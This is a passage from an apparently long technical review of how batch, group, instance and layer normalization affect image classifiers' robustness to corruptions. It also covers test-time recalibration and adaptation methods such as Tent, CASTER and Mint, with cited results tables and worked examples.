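GN beats frozen BN at all three depths, by 4.3, 1.4 and 3.9 points. Recalibrated BN beats GN by more, between 7.4 and 10.2 points. Adding layers also helps more than replacing BN, since a ResNet-101 with frozen BN has a lower mCE than a ResNet-50 with GN or Fixup.

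Benz and colleagues trained their own ResNet-50 with GN and got an mCE of 71.5, within a point of Schneider and colleagues' 72.4. This is good evidence that the GN result is not due to chance in one training run. The evidence that GN beats frozen BN is a little weaker, because both groups took their main BN figure from the same public network, and any bias from how that network was trained could affect both comparisons.

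Schneider and colleagues trained all their GN and Fixup networks with the same learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but they don't state which data augmentation they used. Augmentation alone can produce differences of this size. Asgari Taghanaki, Gholami and colleagues (2022) report in *Counterbalancing Teacher* that Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, lowers a WideResNet's error on CIFAR-10-C from 26.9% to 22.3%.

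### Why instance normalization goes from best to worst

In Benz and colleagues' ResNets, IN is the best layer on CIFAR-10-C without recalibration and the worst on ImageNet-C. GN beats frozen BN on both test sets, so the trend reverses on ImageNet-C only for IN, although they say it reverses for both GN and IN.

Much of the reversal comes from clean accuracy. Benz and colleagues do not report it for these networks, but their paper on adversarial vulnerability gives the clean accuracy of the same architectures with each layer:

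| Network and dataset | No normalization | BN | GN | LN | IN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 95.6 | 92.6 | 90.4 | 93.4 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 66.5 | 70.5 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 63.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 71.6 | 76.5 | 74.7 | 71.1 | 68.0 |

Clean accuracy is about two points lower with IN than with BN on CIFAR-10, and more than eight points lower on ImageNet with the ResNet-50. Dividing accuracy on corrupted images by clean accuracy roughly corrects for these different starting points. On ImageNet-C, the ResNet-50 keeps about 51% of its clean accuracy with IN or frozen BN, and 58% with GN. These percentages are valid only if the networks in the two papers are comparable.

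Burns and Steinhardt measured clean and corrupted accuracy on the same networks, so their figures don't need this assumption. On TinyImageNet-C, their WideResNet keeps 39% of its clean accuracy with frozen BN, 39% with GN and 38% with IN. By this measure, GN and IN are about as fragile as BN, and their corrupted accuracy is lower because they learned the original task less well. On CIFAR-10-C, the network keeps 76% with frozen BN and 87% with GN or IN. Recalibrated BN keeps the most on both datasets, with 66% on TinyImageNet-C and 90% on CIFAR-10-C.

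IN's low clean accuracy on larger datasets fits Labatie and colleagues' argument that IN discards information about how strongly each channel responds to an image as a whole. A network that must separate 200 or 1,000 classes may need this information more than one that separates ten. Removing the scale and shift parameters also hurt IN more on the harder task, lowering its clean accuracy from 45.3% to 29.5% on TinyImageNet but only from 93.5% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10.

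Nado and colleagues found a different weakness of IN on CIFAR-10-C. When they trained a ResNet-20 with each normalization layer, IN improved calibration considerably but reduced accuracy. With ε = 0.1 at test time, IN had a lower calibration error than recalibrated BN but was clearly less accurate.

A large ε makes IN normalize less fully. If a channel's standard deviation over the positions of one image is only 0.1, IN with ε = 0.001 raises it to about 0.95, almost the same as for a channel that responds strongly. With ε = 0.1, IN raises it only to about 0.30, so the weak response stays weak. Nado and colleagues compare the effect of ε in BN to temperature scaling, because a larger divisor shrinks the values that later layers receive and makes the network less confident.

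### Groups, tuning and augmentation

The number of groups made little difference to GN on clean ImageNet images in Wu and He's experiments, but it can make a large difference on corrupted ones. Burns and Steinhardt tried three settings in the same network:

| Groups | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | TinyImageNet | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (whole-image LN) | 92.5 | 76.8 | 56.5 | 22.1 |
| 4 | 93.3 | 78.2 | 59.3 | 23.2 |
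| 16 | 93.9 | 81.7 | 58.1 | 22.9 |

Increasing the number of groups in GN from 1 to 16 raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.3 points and corrupted accuracy by 4.9. This is expected in theory, because smaller groups cancel more of a shift in a single channel. IN cancels the whole shift, but its accuracy of 81.4% is no higher than that of GN with 16 groups, perhaps because IN also discards more information. On TinyImageNet-C, varying the number of groups changed accuracy by only about a point.

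Nado and colleagues' GN network had only two groups, which made it close to whole-image LN. It also used weight standardization, which rescales each filter's weights to mean 0 and variance 1, so the normalization layer was not the only difference from the BN network. Recalibrated BN was more accurate and better calibrated than the GN network, but the small number of groups may have put GN at a disadvantage.

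Nado and colleagues tuned each network separately, with 100 random trials of the learning rate and other training settings. Burns and Steinhardt instead used their BN network's settings for every type of normalization. Sharing settings can favor the type they were originally chosen for, even though it looks fairer. Accuracy on clean images suggests that this is a problem for GN. On ImageNet, GN was half a percentage point less accurate than BN in Wu and He's ResNet-50, but almost two points less accurate in Benz and colleagues' ResNet-50.

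The batch size used in training can widen the gap further. Gunawan, Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Group Normalization*, trained a ResNet-50 with batches of 8 to 128 images and recorded these clean accuracies:

| Dataset | Layer | Batches of 8 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BN | 95.2 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | GN | 94.0 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | BN | 78.7 | 77.9 |
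| CIFAR-100 | GN | 75.3 | 63.9 |

GN's statistics do not depend on the batch size, so the drop on CIFAR-100 must mean that training went worse for some other reason. Burns and Steinhardt used batches of 128 and settings chosen for BN, so their GN and IN networks may also have trained poorly on the harder dataset. This would help explain the low clean accuracies on TinyImageNet.

Gunawan and colleagues also conclude that GN is more sensitive to distortion than BN, but they distorted activations during training rather than test images. They added Gaussian noise to the output of each normalization layer while training a VGG-11. The noise had a standard deviation of 1.001, about as large as the normalized signal. The GN network's gradients vanished and its training stalled, while the BN network continued to learn. This is evidence about how well the layers support training, not about how a trained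 network handles fog or sensor noise, so it does not contradict the results on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C.

Data augmentation can change the comparison too. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues trained a WideResNet-40-2, a ResNeXt and an all-convolutional network without augmentation or dropout (randomly switching off units during training). The networks without normalization had lower error on CIFAR-10-C than those with BN, LN or IN. Training without augmentation isolates the effect of the layer, but it also produces unusually fragile networks. They report an error of 39.6% for their ordinary WideResNet under these conditions, compared with 26.9% for the same architecture with standard augmentation. Removing normalization might help less when random crops and flips have already made the network less fragile.

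Distinguishing between removing normalization and replacing it also helps to reconcile the CIFAR-10-C results. Nado and colleagues found that a Fixup network was accurate on clean images but lost accuracy under corruption much as frozen BN did. Galloway and colleagues' Fixup network beat frozen BN by only 1.6 points on average, a difference that would be hard to see in a plot. GN and IN beat frozen BN by about 7 to 9 points in the networks of Benz and colleagues and of Burns and Steinhardt, probably because GN and IN cancel some of the corruption in each image, which a network without normalization does not do. On ImageNet-C, though, Schneider and colleagues found almost no difference between Fixup and GN in the ResNet-50, so this explanation may apply only to small images.

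### The argument that batch normalization causes fragility

Researchers disagree about whether these comparisons show that BN itself makes a network less robust. Some think training with BN makes a network rely on more fragile features, so its weights would be less robust even with perfect statistics. Others think corruption shifts the activations of every network, and BN only makes the shift visible through its stored means and variances.

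Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the view that BN changes what a network learns. They consider linear regression with more features than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly. Training by gradient descent tends to find the set with the smallest squares:

$$\min_w \sum_i w_i^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Xw=Y$$

Here X holds the features of the training examples and Y their labels. If each feature is first divided by its standard deviation σᵢ, the weights on the original features solve a different problem:

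$$\min_w \sum_i \sigma_i^2 w_i^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Xw=Y$$

A large weight on a feature with a small σᵢ now adds little to the sum. Normalization therefore encourages the model to use features that vary little in the training data, even if they are easily disturbed.

A small example shows how normalization changes the effect of noise. Suppose the label is 1 or −1, feature A always equals twice the label, and feature B equals the label. The weights for A and B are 0.4 and 0.2 without normalization, and 0.25 and 0.5 with it. Both models predict perfectly on clean data. The table shows the standard deviation of the prediction error when independent noise disturbs the two features.

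| Noise in the features | Without normalization | With normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 1 in both | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Standard deviation of 2 in A and 1 in B | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The model without normalization is more robust to noise that disturbs all features equally, while the normalized model is more robust to noise that disturbs each feature in proportion to its usual spread. This follows from the quantity each model minimizes. Similarly, VGG16 networks without normalization did better on pixel noise and worse on fog and contrast. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because fog may not disturb the channels of a deep network in proportion to their spread.

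The theory is also limited to cases with no more training examples than features, since with more examples both methods find the same weights. It applies to features scaled by their spread across the training set, as in BN. LN and IN use the statistics of one image, so the theory does not explain why they also did worse than no normalization in Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' experiment.

Another experiment tested the theory on handwritten digits. A network had to tell twos from threes, and every three in the training set had a red and a blue square added to it, which were removed at test time. The network with BN had relied mostly on the squares and failed, while the same network without BN had also learned the shapes of the digits and stayed accurate. This supports the theory when the shortcut is built to have low variance, but real corruptions don't usually remove a feature that identifies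 a whole class.

Benz, Zhang and Kweon make a related argument about "non-robust features", meaning patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. To measure how much a network depends on them, they took an image x with label y and a noisy copy x + ν, and compared the gradients of the loss ℓ with respect to the two inputs:

$$\mathrm{E}\left[\cos\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x,y),\ \nabla_x\,\ell(x+\nu,y)\big)\right]$$

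A value near 1 means that small noise hardly changes how the network responds to its input. BN, IN, LN and GN all lowered this value throughout ordinary training. BN had little effect on it when the network trained on adversarial examples.

This suggests that any kind of normalization can make networks more sensitive to noise under ordinary training, and that the effect depends on the training data. If so, replacing BN with GN would not avoid the problem. However, the measure concerns small changes to an image, and sensitivity to small noise might not predict accuracy under severe blur or fog.

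*Counterbalancing Teacher* also tries to keep BN while avoiding fragile features. It first trains a copy of the network without BN, then trains the BN network to both classify the images and match the copy's internal features. This lowered a WideResNet's error on CIFAR-10-C from 39.6% to 25.7%, without using augmentation or any test images. Since the final network still had BN and frozen statistics, better weights alone can prevent many of the errors. Standard augmentation with random crops and flips does nearly as well, with an error of 26.9%.

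### The argument that it only exposes a shift

Schneider and colleagues conclude that BN "itself is not the reason" for errors on corrupted images, because GN and Fixup improve robustness only slightly, while recalibrated BN is much better than either. In their view, networks without BN have the same kind of internal shift, but their weights absorb it, which makes it harder to correct than outdated BN statistics.

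Nado and colleagues' measurements support the first part of this, since corruption also shifted the last hidden layer's activations in their LN, GN and IN networks. The ResNet-50 accuracy figures support it too. From clean images to ImageNet-C, the frozen BN network loses about 37 points of accuracy and the Fixup network about 33. Removing BN therefore avoids only about an eighth of the loss, assuming the two networks were otherwise trained equivalently. BN cannot be the main cause of corruption errors on ImageNet-C if most of them remain without it.

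The large lead of recalibrated BN is weaker evidence than it looks, because recalibration uses up to 50,000 unlabelled images with the same corruption, while GN and Fixup classify each image alone. A fairer comparison gives BN only the image it is classifying. In that setting, with a prior weight of 16, Schneider and colleagues' BN network has an mCE of 71.4, against 72.0 for Fixup and 72.4 for GN. Partly updating the statistics therefore closes BN's whole gap with GN and Fixup in ResNet-50, so the weights learned with BN seem about as robust on average as those learned without it.

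An average over corruptions can still hide a difference on noise, where Galloway and colleagues found BN most harmful. Both explanations predict this, because noise moves activation means and variances furthest from their stored values and also destroys the fine texture that a BN network may rely on. Comparing recalibrated BN with an unnormalized network of the same design on noise alone would help separate the two. If recalibration closed the gap, outdated statistics would be enough to explain it; otherwise, the learned features would be a more likely cause.

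Schneider and colleagues' results on other kinds of images suggest that the stored averages don't explain all of the difference between the networks. The table shows ResNet-50 accuracy on ObjectNet, which has unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, and on ImageNet-R, which has artistic renditions.

| Test set | Frozen BN | Recalibrated BN | GN | Fixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 21.8 | 24.0 | 29.2 | 28.5 |
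| ImageNet-R | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.8 | 35.0 |

On ObjectNet, Fixup is 6.7 points more accurate than frozen BN and 4.5 points more accurate than recalibrated BN, although it does not adjust to the test images. Its advantage must therefore come from its weights, which could result from the absence of BN or from some other difference in training. On ImageNet-R, Fixup is slightly less accurate than frozen BN, so removing BN does not make a network more robust to every kind of change. On the corruptions in ImageNet-C, the evidence favors Schneider and colleagues' view. On CIFAR-10-C, the choice of layer matters more, and the effect of BN on the learned features is still plausibly part of the explanation.

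## Released models, transformers and the effect of large pretraining

The networks in those comparisons are small by current standards, and most were trained only on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Released models are often larger and trained on far more images, but two of them rarely differ only in normalization. A set of VGG networks in torchvision is an exception. This PyTorch library also supplied the ResNet-50 in several of the studies above.

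### The VGG pairs

Torchvision offers VGG networks of four depths, each with and without BN. Galloway and colleagues tested all eight on ImageNet images with added Gaussian noise whose standard deviation was half that of the pixel values. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true label is among the network's five best guesses.

| Network | Clean, no BN | Clean, BN | Noise, no BN | Noise, BN |
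|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 88.6 | 89.8 | 49.2 | 50.0 |
| VGG-13 | 89.3 | 90.4 | 52.6 | 52.1 |
| VGG-16 | 90.4 | 91.5 | 60.7 | 65.4 |
| VGG-19 | 90.9 | 91.8 | 64.9 | 68.8 |

Under noise, the BN version is four to five points more accurate at the two greater depths and about equal at the other two. On CIFAR-10-C, BN lowered the accuracy of the same team's VGG13 by about 21 points under Gaussian noise, so BN does not always harm VGG networks under noise. On images with small changes computed to cause mistakes, BN lowered accuracy in all four pairs, by 8.5 to 11 points, so results for such attacks are a poor guide to results for random noise.

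BN may lead in the deeper pairs because deep plain networks are hard to train without it. On CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues could not get an unnormalized VGG with more than 13 layers to train from a standard initialization. The library's unnormalized VGG-16 and VGG-19 might also have trained less well than their BN versions, but there is no evidence of this in clean accuracy, where the gap is about one point at every depth.

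Each version is a single trained network, so a half-point difference is not meaningful. Hendrycks and Dietterich probably used the same VGG-19 pair when they found BN better on all 15 corruptions, since Benz and colleagues report the same mCE, 81.6, for torchvision's VGG-19 with BN. The two findings should count as one piece of evidence.

The same tests show that comparing normalization layers across architectures can be misleading. Torchvision's ResNet-18, which has BN, matches the unnormalized VGG-11 on clean images (88.7% against 88.6%) but reaches 79.6% under noise, a lead of 30 points. VGG-11 with BN leads VGG-11 without it by less than one point. Networks with the same normalization layer can also differ widely. DenseNet-161 and ResNet-50 both use BN and have 29 and 26 million parameters, yet their mCEs are 66.4 and 76.7. That gap is more than twice the 4.3 points between GN and frozen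 BN in Schneider and colleagues' ResNet-50.

### Where recalibration stops helping

Recalibration typically lowers the mCE of networks trained only on ImageNet by about ten points. Schneider and colleagues found no such gain in two ResNeXt-101 networks that Facebook had pretrained on Instagram pictures with rough labels and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) points out that the smaller of the two has the same architecture as a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet, so any difference between them comes from the training data.

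The table gives mCEs from Schneider and colleagues. The last three networks come from SimCLRv2, which pretrains networks on ImageNet images without labels and then fine-tunes them with labels.

| Network | Training | Frozen | Recalibrated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, 32x8d | ImageNet | 66.6 | 56.7 | −9.9 |
| ResNeXt-101, 32x8d | Instagram, then ImageNet | 51.7 | 51.6 | −0.1 |
| ResNeXt-101, 32x48d | Instagram, then ImageNet | 45.7 | 47.3 | +1.6 |
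| ResNet-50 | SimCLRv2 | 72.4 | 68.0 | −4.4 |
| ResNet-101 | SimCLRv2 | 66.6 | 65.1 | −1.5 |
| ResNet-152 | SimCLRv2 | 63.7 | 64.2 | +0.5 |

Pretraining on Instagram images lowered the frozen mCE by 14.9 points, about 1.5 times the reduction from recalibrating the network without that pretraining. Schneider and colleagues report 3.5 billion Instagram images, while *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* gives about one billion for the released networks. Even the lower figure is nearly 800 times the size of ImageNet's training set.

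Nado and colleagues found a similar exception in an EfficientNet, a convolutional network with BN. Recalibration made it worse on ImageNet-C. The network had been trained with Noisy Student, a method in which a network learns from the labels another network gives to unlabelled pictures, in this case 300 million from Google's JFT dataset.

The two teams explain their exceptions differently. Schneider and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets can remove the shift, so that clean and corrupted images produce the same means and variances inside the network. This would explain a change of −0.1 but not the larger network's loss of 1.6 points, unless that is the same small loss of accuracy that recalibration causes on clean images. Nado and colleagues believe that JFT contains many pictures resembling the corrupted ones. The stored statistics would then already reflect such pictures,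 and would be computed from far more data than a test batch provides.

The second explanation may not apply to the Instagram networks, because they were fine-tuned on ImageNet. By default, PyTorch replaces a tenth of the stored mean with each batch, so less than 0.01% of the original value is left after 100 batches. Unless Facebook froze the stored statistics during fine-tuning, they describe ImageNet pictures, and any lasting effect of the Instagram pictures must be in the weights.

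Nado and colleagues left the question to future work, and no later study appears to have tested either explanation directly. One test would be to measure the distance between clean and corrupted statistics in an Instagram-pretrained network, as Schneider and colleagues did for their ResNet-50.

The SimCLRv2 results indirectly test both explanations and fit neither well. These networks were trained only on ImageNet pictures, yet recalibration helped them much less than it helped ordinary ResNets of the same depths, whose mCEs fell by 9.9 to 14.5 points. Training on altered pictures does not clearly explain the smaller gain. SimCLRv2 trains on heavily altered copies of each picture, with changed colors and blur, which might accustom a network to corruption, but AugMix also trains on altered copies, and recalibration lowered its mCE by 14.3 points. Converting the SimCLRv2 networks from one software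 library to another lowered their clean accuracy by 0.7 points, so a change of half a point in the ResNet-152 may not be meaningful.

### Networks with nothing to recalibrate

A vision transformer's LN layers store no statistics, so recalibration has nothing to replace. Tent, which also trains the scale and shift parameters, could in principle work on these networks, but its standard code adapts only BN layers.

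In *Adapting Without Gradients*, Khazem and Mohamed Serouis (2026) tested two ResNets with BN and four networks with LN: the transformers ViT-B/16, DeiT-B and Swin-T, and the convolutional ConvNeXt-T. The table gives average accuracy over 19 corruptions and five severities. SAR is a method related to Tent whose code also accepts LN and GN layers, and CASTER is their own method.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, BN | CIFAR-10-C, LN | CIFAR-100-C, BN | CIFAR-100-C, LN |
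|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 72.0 | 86.7 | 48.4 | 65.1 |
| Tent | 85.7 | 86.7 | 62.9 | 65.1 |
| SAR | 85.7 | 87.3 | 62.9 | 66.1 |
| CASTER | 85.7 | 87.4 | 63.4 | 68.1 |

On the LN networks, Tent has no parameters to train, so its predictions are exactly those of the frozen network. Averaging over all six networks would give Tent a gain of about 4.6 points on CIFAR-10-C, although the gain is zero for the LN networks and 13.7 points for the others. Khazem and Mohamed Serouis stress that the zero gain reflects a limit of the usual code and does not mean that lowering entropy cannot work with LN.

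CASTER applies the idea behind recalibration to the features that a network passes to its final classification step, whatever normalization it uses. Before deployment, it stores the mean and covariance of each class's features on clean images, in a small set of directions that separate the classes well. For each test batch, it estimates one straight-line map from the clean features to the test features:

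$$A=(C_t+\lambda I)^{1/2}(C_s+\lambda I)^{-1/2},\qquad b=m_t-A\,m_s$$

Here m and C are the mean and covariance of all the features, s denotes clean images, t denotes the test batch, and λ is a small constant that stabilizes the estimate. CASTER applies this map to every stored class and assigns each test image to the class that fits it best. If a single feature changes like the example channel, from a mean of 1 and standard deviation of 2 on clean images to a mean of 3 and standard deviation of 3 on noisy ones, A and b are both 1.5 when λ is negligible. A class with a clean mean of 2 then has an expected mean of 4.5 on the noisy images. CASTER therefore adjusts the stored classes to match the test features, whereas recalibration moves the test activations back to the range the network was trained on.

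This correction removed 49% of the BN networks' errors on CIFAR-10-C and 29% on CIFAR-100-C, but only 5% and 9% of the LN networks' errors. The LN networks may have had a smaller common shift to correct. They also made far fewer errors before the correction, and those errors may have been harder to fix.

CASTER depends on seeing enough of the classes in each batch. On ImageNet-C, with 64 images per batch and 1,000 classes, it lost 21.2 points when it applied its map unconditionally. A built-in check guards against this. It maps the confidently classified test features back to the clean feature space and measures how far each class average lands from its stored mean, relative to the distance between the two closest classes. If the largest of these relative distances is too great, or too few classes are present, CASTER keeps the frozen network's predictions. The check rejected every ImageNet-C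 batch, so CASTER gained nothing, while SAR gained 4.6 points. It is evidently much easier to estimate one mean and variance per channel from 64 images than to work out where 1,000 classes have moved.

### Shifts that differ from token to token

Corrections like recalibration apply the same change to every image, so they can remove only the part of a shift that images share. Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, measured how large that part is in three models that answer questions about pictures (InternVL3-2B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Ovis2-4B). In each, a transformer turns the picture into tokens and a language model processes all of them, whereas a classifier usually uses only one vector per image, such as the average of the tokens.

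If δ is the change that a corruption causes in token t of image i, it splits into four parts:

$$\delta_{it}=\mu+(\mu_t-\mu)+(m_i-\mu)+r_{it}$$

Here μ is the average change over all tokens and images, μₜ is the average at one position, and mᵢ is the average within one image. The remainder r varies between tokens within an image. The squared sizes of the four parts, summed over all tokens, add up to the total squared shift, so each part accounts for a definite share of that total.

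A small example shows why the share depends on what the next stage reads. Suppose each image has two tokens with one number each, and a corruption changes them as follows:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Image average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Image B | −1 | 3 | 1 |

The squared changes sum to 20. Subtracting the common change of 1 from every token leaves 2, −2, −2 and 2, whose squares sum to 16, so a shared correction removes only a fifth of that total. But both image averages moved by 1, so the same correction restores them completely.

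The real models behave similarly. The remainder was the large majority of the token shift at every layer measured, but the common part dominated at nearly every layer after averaging over each image's tokens. Even in an early layer, where shared corrections are most likely to work, only noise and contrast produced a sizable common part, and it was at most 30%.

Piórczyński and colleagues then matched the mean and variance of each token dimension to their clean values, as recalibration does for BN channels. They tested this on 765 multiple-choice questions about real-world scenes, with 15 corruptions at the highest severity. Corruption had lowered accuracy by 8 to 12 points, and the best version of the correction recovered 1.0 to 1.6 points. That version estimated separate statistics for each token position and corrected the most shifted layers most strongly. Accuracy improved most under contrast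 and defocus blur, which act smoothly over the whole image.

More flexible corrections did little better. A small neural network trained on matched pairs of clean and corrupted tokens recovered at most a quarter of the lost accuracy, and such pairs would not be available in real deployment. Moving each token toward its own clean value restored accuracy in Qwen2.5-VL-3B in proportion to how far the tokens moved. The repair therefore requires information specific to each token, which overall means and variances do not contain.

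Matching means and variances worked far better for a simple classifier than for the language models. Piórczyński and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the averaged tokens of clean images to recognize five types of scene. Corruption lowered its accuracy from 94.5% to 57.6%, and the correction raised it to 84.0%. When they applied the same kind of correction at the same layer to every token, the language models' answers did not improve. The five scene types were clusters they had found in the clean features, so the classifier may be unusually sensitive to a shift in the average, and its accuracy unusually easy to restore. The study also tested only three models, of two to four billion parameters, on one set of questions.

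### Training layer normalization on CLIP

CLIP, like an ordinary classifier, represents each image as one vector. It compares this embedding with the embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the closest caption. In *Mint*, Bao, Deng and He (2025) found that as corruption becomes more severe, CLIP's image embeddings become more alike, with less variance both between and within classes. Across 76 conditions on CIFAR-100-C, the variance between classes had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy.

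Their explanation starts from the fact that CLIP scales every embedding to length 1. In a simplified model with two classes, let c be the squared size of the class signal, r that of features irrelevant to the class, d that of a change common to all corrupted images, and n that of random noise. At severity s, the variances between and within classes are

$$V_{\text{between}}=\frac{c}{c+r+s^2(d+n)},\qquad V_{\text{within}}=\frac{r+s^2n}{c+r+s^2(d+n)}$$

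With c = 4, r = 12, d = 12 and n = 4, raising s from 0 to 1 halves the between-class variance from 0.25 to 0.125 and lowers the within-class variance from 0.75 to 0.5. The common change takes up the rest of the fixed length. Removing this change before scaling would restore the between-class variance only to 0.20, because the noise remains. The model has a single LN layer without mean subtraction, so it illustrates the mechanism but cannot predict how large the effect is in CLIP.

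Mint, the method named in the title, trains the scale and shift parameters of CLIP's LN layers to push the classes apart again:

1. Take CLIP's own guesses as labels, and keep running averages of the embeddings, one for each guessed class and one for all images.
2. Compute the change in the LN parameters that would increase the variance between guessed classes, and average it with the changes computed for earlier batches.
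3. Apply one update and classify the batch, using caption embeddings that have moved slightly toward the class averages.
4. Reset the network but keep the running averages for the next batch.

At the highest severity, Mint raised accuracy from 59.0% to 71.0% on CIFAR-10-C, from 35.8% to 44.1% on CIFAR-100-C and from 39.6% to 47.0% on ImageNet-C, using a different size of CLIP for each. When given one image at a time, it still reached 70.5%, 43.1% and 45.8%. Part of the gain may come from adjusting the captions rather than the LN parameters.

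LN networks can thus benefit from adaptation, but less directly than BN networks. LN does not remove changes in the pattern across channels, and correcting each channel with a single mean and variance can undo only the part of those changes that images and tokens share. That can be enough for a model that uses one averaged vector, but it was not enough for the models that use every token. Training the scale and shift, as Mint and SAR do, can also weaken channels that mostly carry the corruption, though this training can be unstable.

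CLIP and the multimodal models also learned from very large collections of pictures, yet corruption still shifts their average features. If pretraining removed the shift in Facebook's Instagram-trained networks, the number of pictures cannot be the only reason.

### Why a transformer's lower error is not evidence for layer normalization

In Khazem and Mohamed Serouis' tests, the frozen LN networks were 14.7 points more accurate than the frozen BN networks on CIFAR-10-C and 16.7 points more accurate on CIFAR-100-C. The normalization layer could account for a good part of the difference on CIFAR-10-C. In the same-architecture comparisons, replacing frozen BN with GN or IN raised accuracy on that benchmark by 7 to 9 points, and Tent, which starts by replacing the BN statistics, closes nearly all of the gap there.

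However, both BN networks are ResNets and none of the LN networks is, so any other difference between the two groups would explain the gap equally well. Attention, which transformers use to exchange information between tokens, is unlikely to be the cause, because ConvNeXt-T does not use it and the LN networks' results vary so little that ConvNeXt-T must be within about 1.5 points of their average. But ConvNeXt-T's designers borrowed many other features from transformers, including their training method. The averages are also given without the groups' clean accuracies, so the LN networks may simply be better classifiers.

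Training data alone can produce gaps of this size. The ResNet-50 that Schneider and colleagues trained with GN on ImageNet has an mCE of 72.4. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports 55.0 for a ResNet-50 with GN from BigTransfer, a family of networks pretrained on large labelled collections. This network was also trained to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. The two ResNet-50s have the same normalization layer and basic design, but their mCEs differ by 17.4 points, four times the difference between GN and frozen BN in Schneider and colleagues' ResNet-50. Training the BigTransfer network's scale and shift parameters on the test images, with its own predictions as labels, lowered its mCE only to 54.4.

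Results for whole-image LN in convolutional networks also cannot show whether using LN instead of BN changes a transformer's robustness to corruptions. A fair test would train one transformer design several times with LN and several times with BN, using the same images and equally careful tuning, and compare the results on ImageNet-C. None of these studies includes such a comparison.

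## Stress tests with mixed corruptions, small batches and skewed classes

Most of the evidence for recalibration comes from ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, where a batch normally contains one corruption at one severity and a random sample of all the classes. A camera in use may produce a mix of foggy and blurred images, a single image, or only boats for an hour. A frozen network gives an image the same label regardless of the other images in the batch, but a recalibrated network's label can change with them. Several groups have tested how badly recalibration can fail under these conditions.

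### When recalibration corrects the wrong thing

Recalibration assumes that a corruption shifts and scales every image and every position in the same way. In *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, Burns and Steinhardt built three small cases that break this assumption and reproduced each with real images.

Recalibration can raise the error even when only the mix of classes changes. Suppose a feature is normally distributed within each class, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −2 for cats and 2 for dogs, and the classifier uses only its sign. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the feature's overall mean is 0 and the error is 2.3%. If cats make up seven eighths of the test images, the overall mean falls to −1.5. Recalibration shifts it back to 0, which also shifts the cats' mean from −2 to −0.5. The classifier then mistakes 31% of the cats for dogs, and its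 overall error rises to 27%, whereas with frozen statistics it would have stayed at 2.3%.

Burns and Steinhardt tested this on CIFAR-10-C by recalibrating on images from only the first few classes, while still letting the network choose any of the ten labels. Accuracy fell as they removed classes, dropping below 50% with a single class. But even with one class, it stayed high if they froze the last 16 of the 37 BN layers. Results were similar on TinyImageNet-C, though the choice between freezing late and early layers mattered less. Freezing the late layers as a precaution sacrifices little of the benefit of recalibration, since Benz and colleagues got most of that benefit on CIFAR-10-C from the front third of the network.

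Another case changes some positions and not others. Let a channel have two positions. The left one is centered on 2 for cats and on 6 for dogs, and the classifier checks whether it is above 4. The right one is centered on 4 for both and carries no information. All have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. If a black border sets the right position to 0 in every image, the classifier should not care. But BN pools both positions, so the channel's mean falls from 4 to 2, and its variance rises from 3 to 6.5. Recalibration turns a left-hand value x into

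$$\tilde x=\sqrt{\frac{3}{6.5}}\,(x-2)+4$$

The cats, originally centered on 2, are now centered on the threshold of 4, so half of them are classified as dogs and the overall error rises from 2.3% to 25%. The paper gives the variances as 1 and 1/2, which omits the spread between classes and between positions. Including that spread doesn't change the conclusion, because the cats are centered on the new mean and scaling doesn't move them from it.

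Burns and Steinhardt blacked out a border a quarter of the image wide on each side, leaving a quarter of the area visible. Recalibration lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 52.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.6% to 11.8% on TinyImageNet. Activation maps showed that accuracy fell because recalibration changed the values in the center, which had been about right, to bring the average over the whole map closer to normal.

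GN, IN and whole-image LN also average over positions, so a border should disturb their statistics, although nobody tested this here. A skewed mix of classes does not affect their statistics, because these methods never average over images. A transformer's LN avoids both problems at its first layer, because it normalizes each token separately.

The remaining case leaves the classes and positions unchanged but varies how common different kinds of image are within a class. Suppose half the cats are centered on −9 and half on −1, and the classifier again uses the sign. If three quarters of the test cats come from the −9 group, the error on cats drops from 8% to 4% because more of them are easy to classify. Matching the old mean and variance then moves the −1 group to about 1.9, on the wrong side of zero, and the error on cats rises to 24%. This example normalizes each class separately, which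 real BN does not do.

Random cropping during training produces a mild version of this, because it adds black padding that test images lack. In one first-layer filter, the padding caused a spike of activations near 0.5. The spike was absent on test images, and recalibration raised all the other activations to compensate. When Burns and Steinhardt computed the new statistics on cropped test images, accuracy rose from 40.1% to 41.8% on TinyImageNet-C but fell from 10.2% to 8.4% on Stylized ImageNet, so the missing padding is not always the main problem.

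The frozen network would have done better in all three cases. A black border and a dark corruption can move a channel's mean by the same amount, and a user without labels would struggle to tell which has happened.

### Batches that mix corruptions

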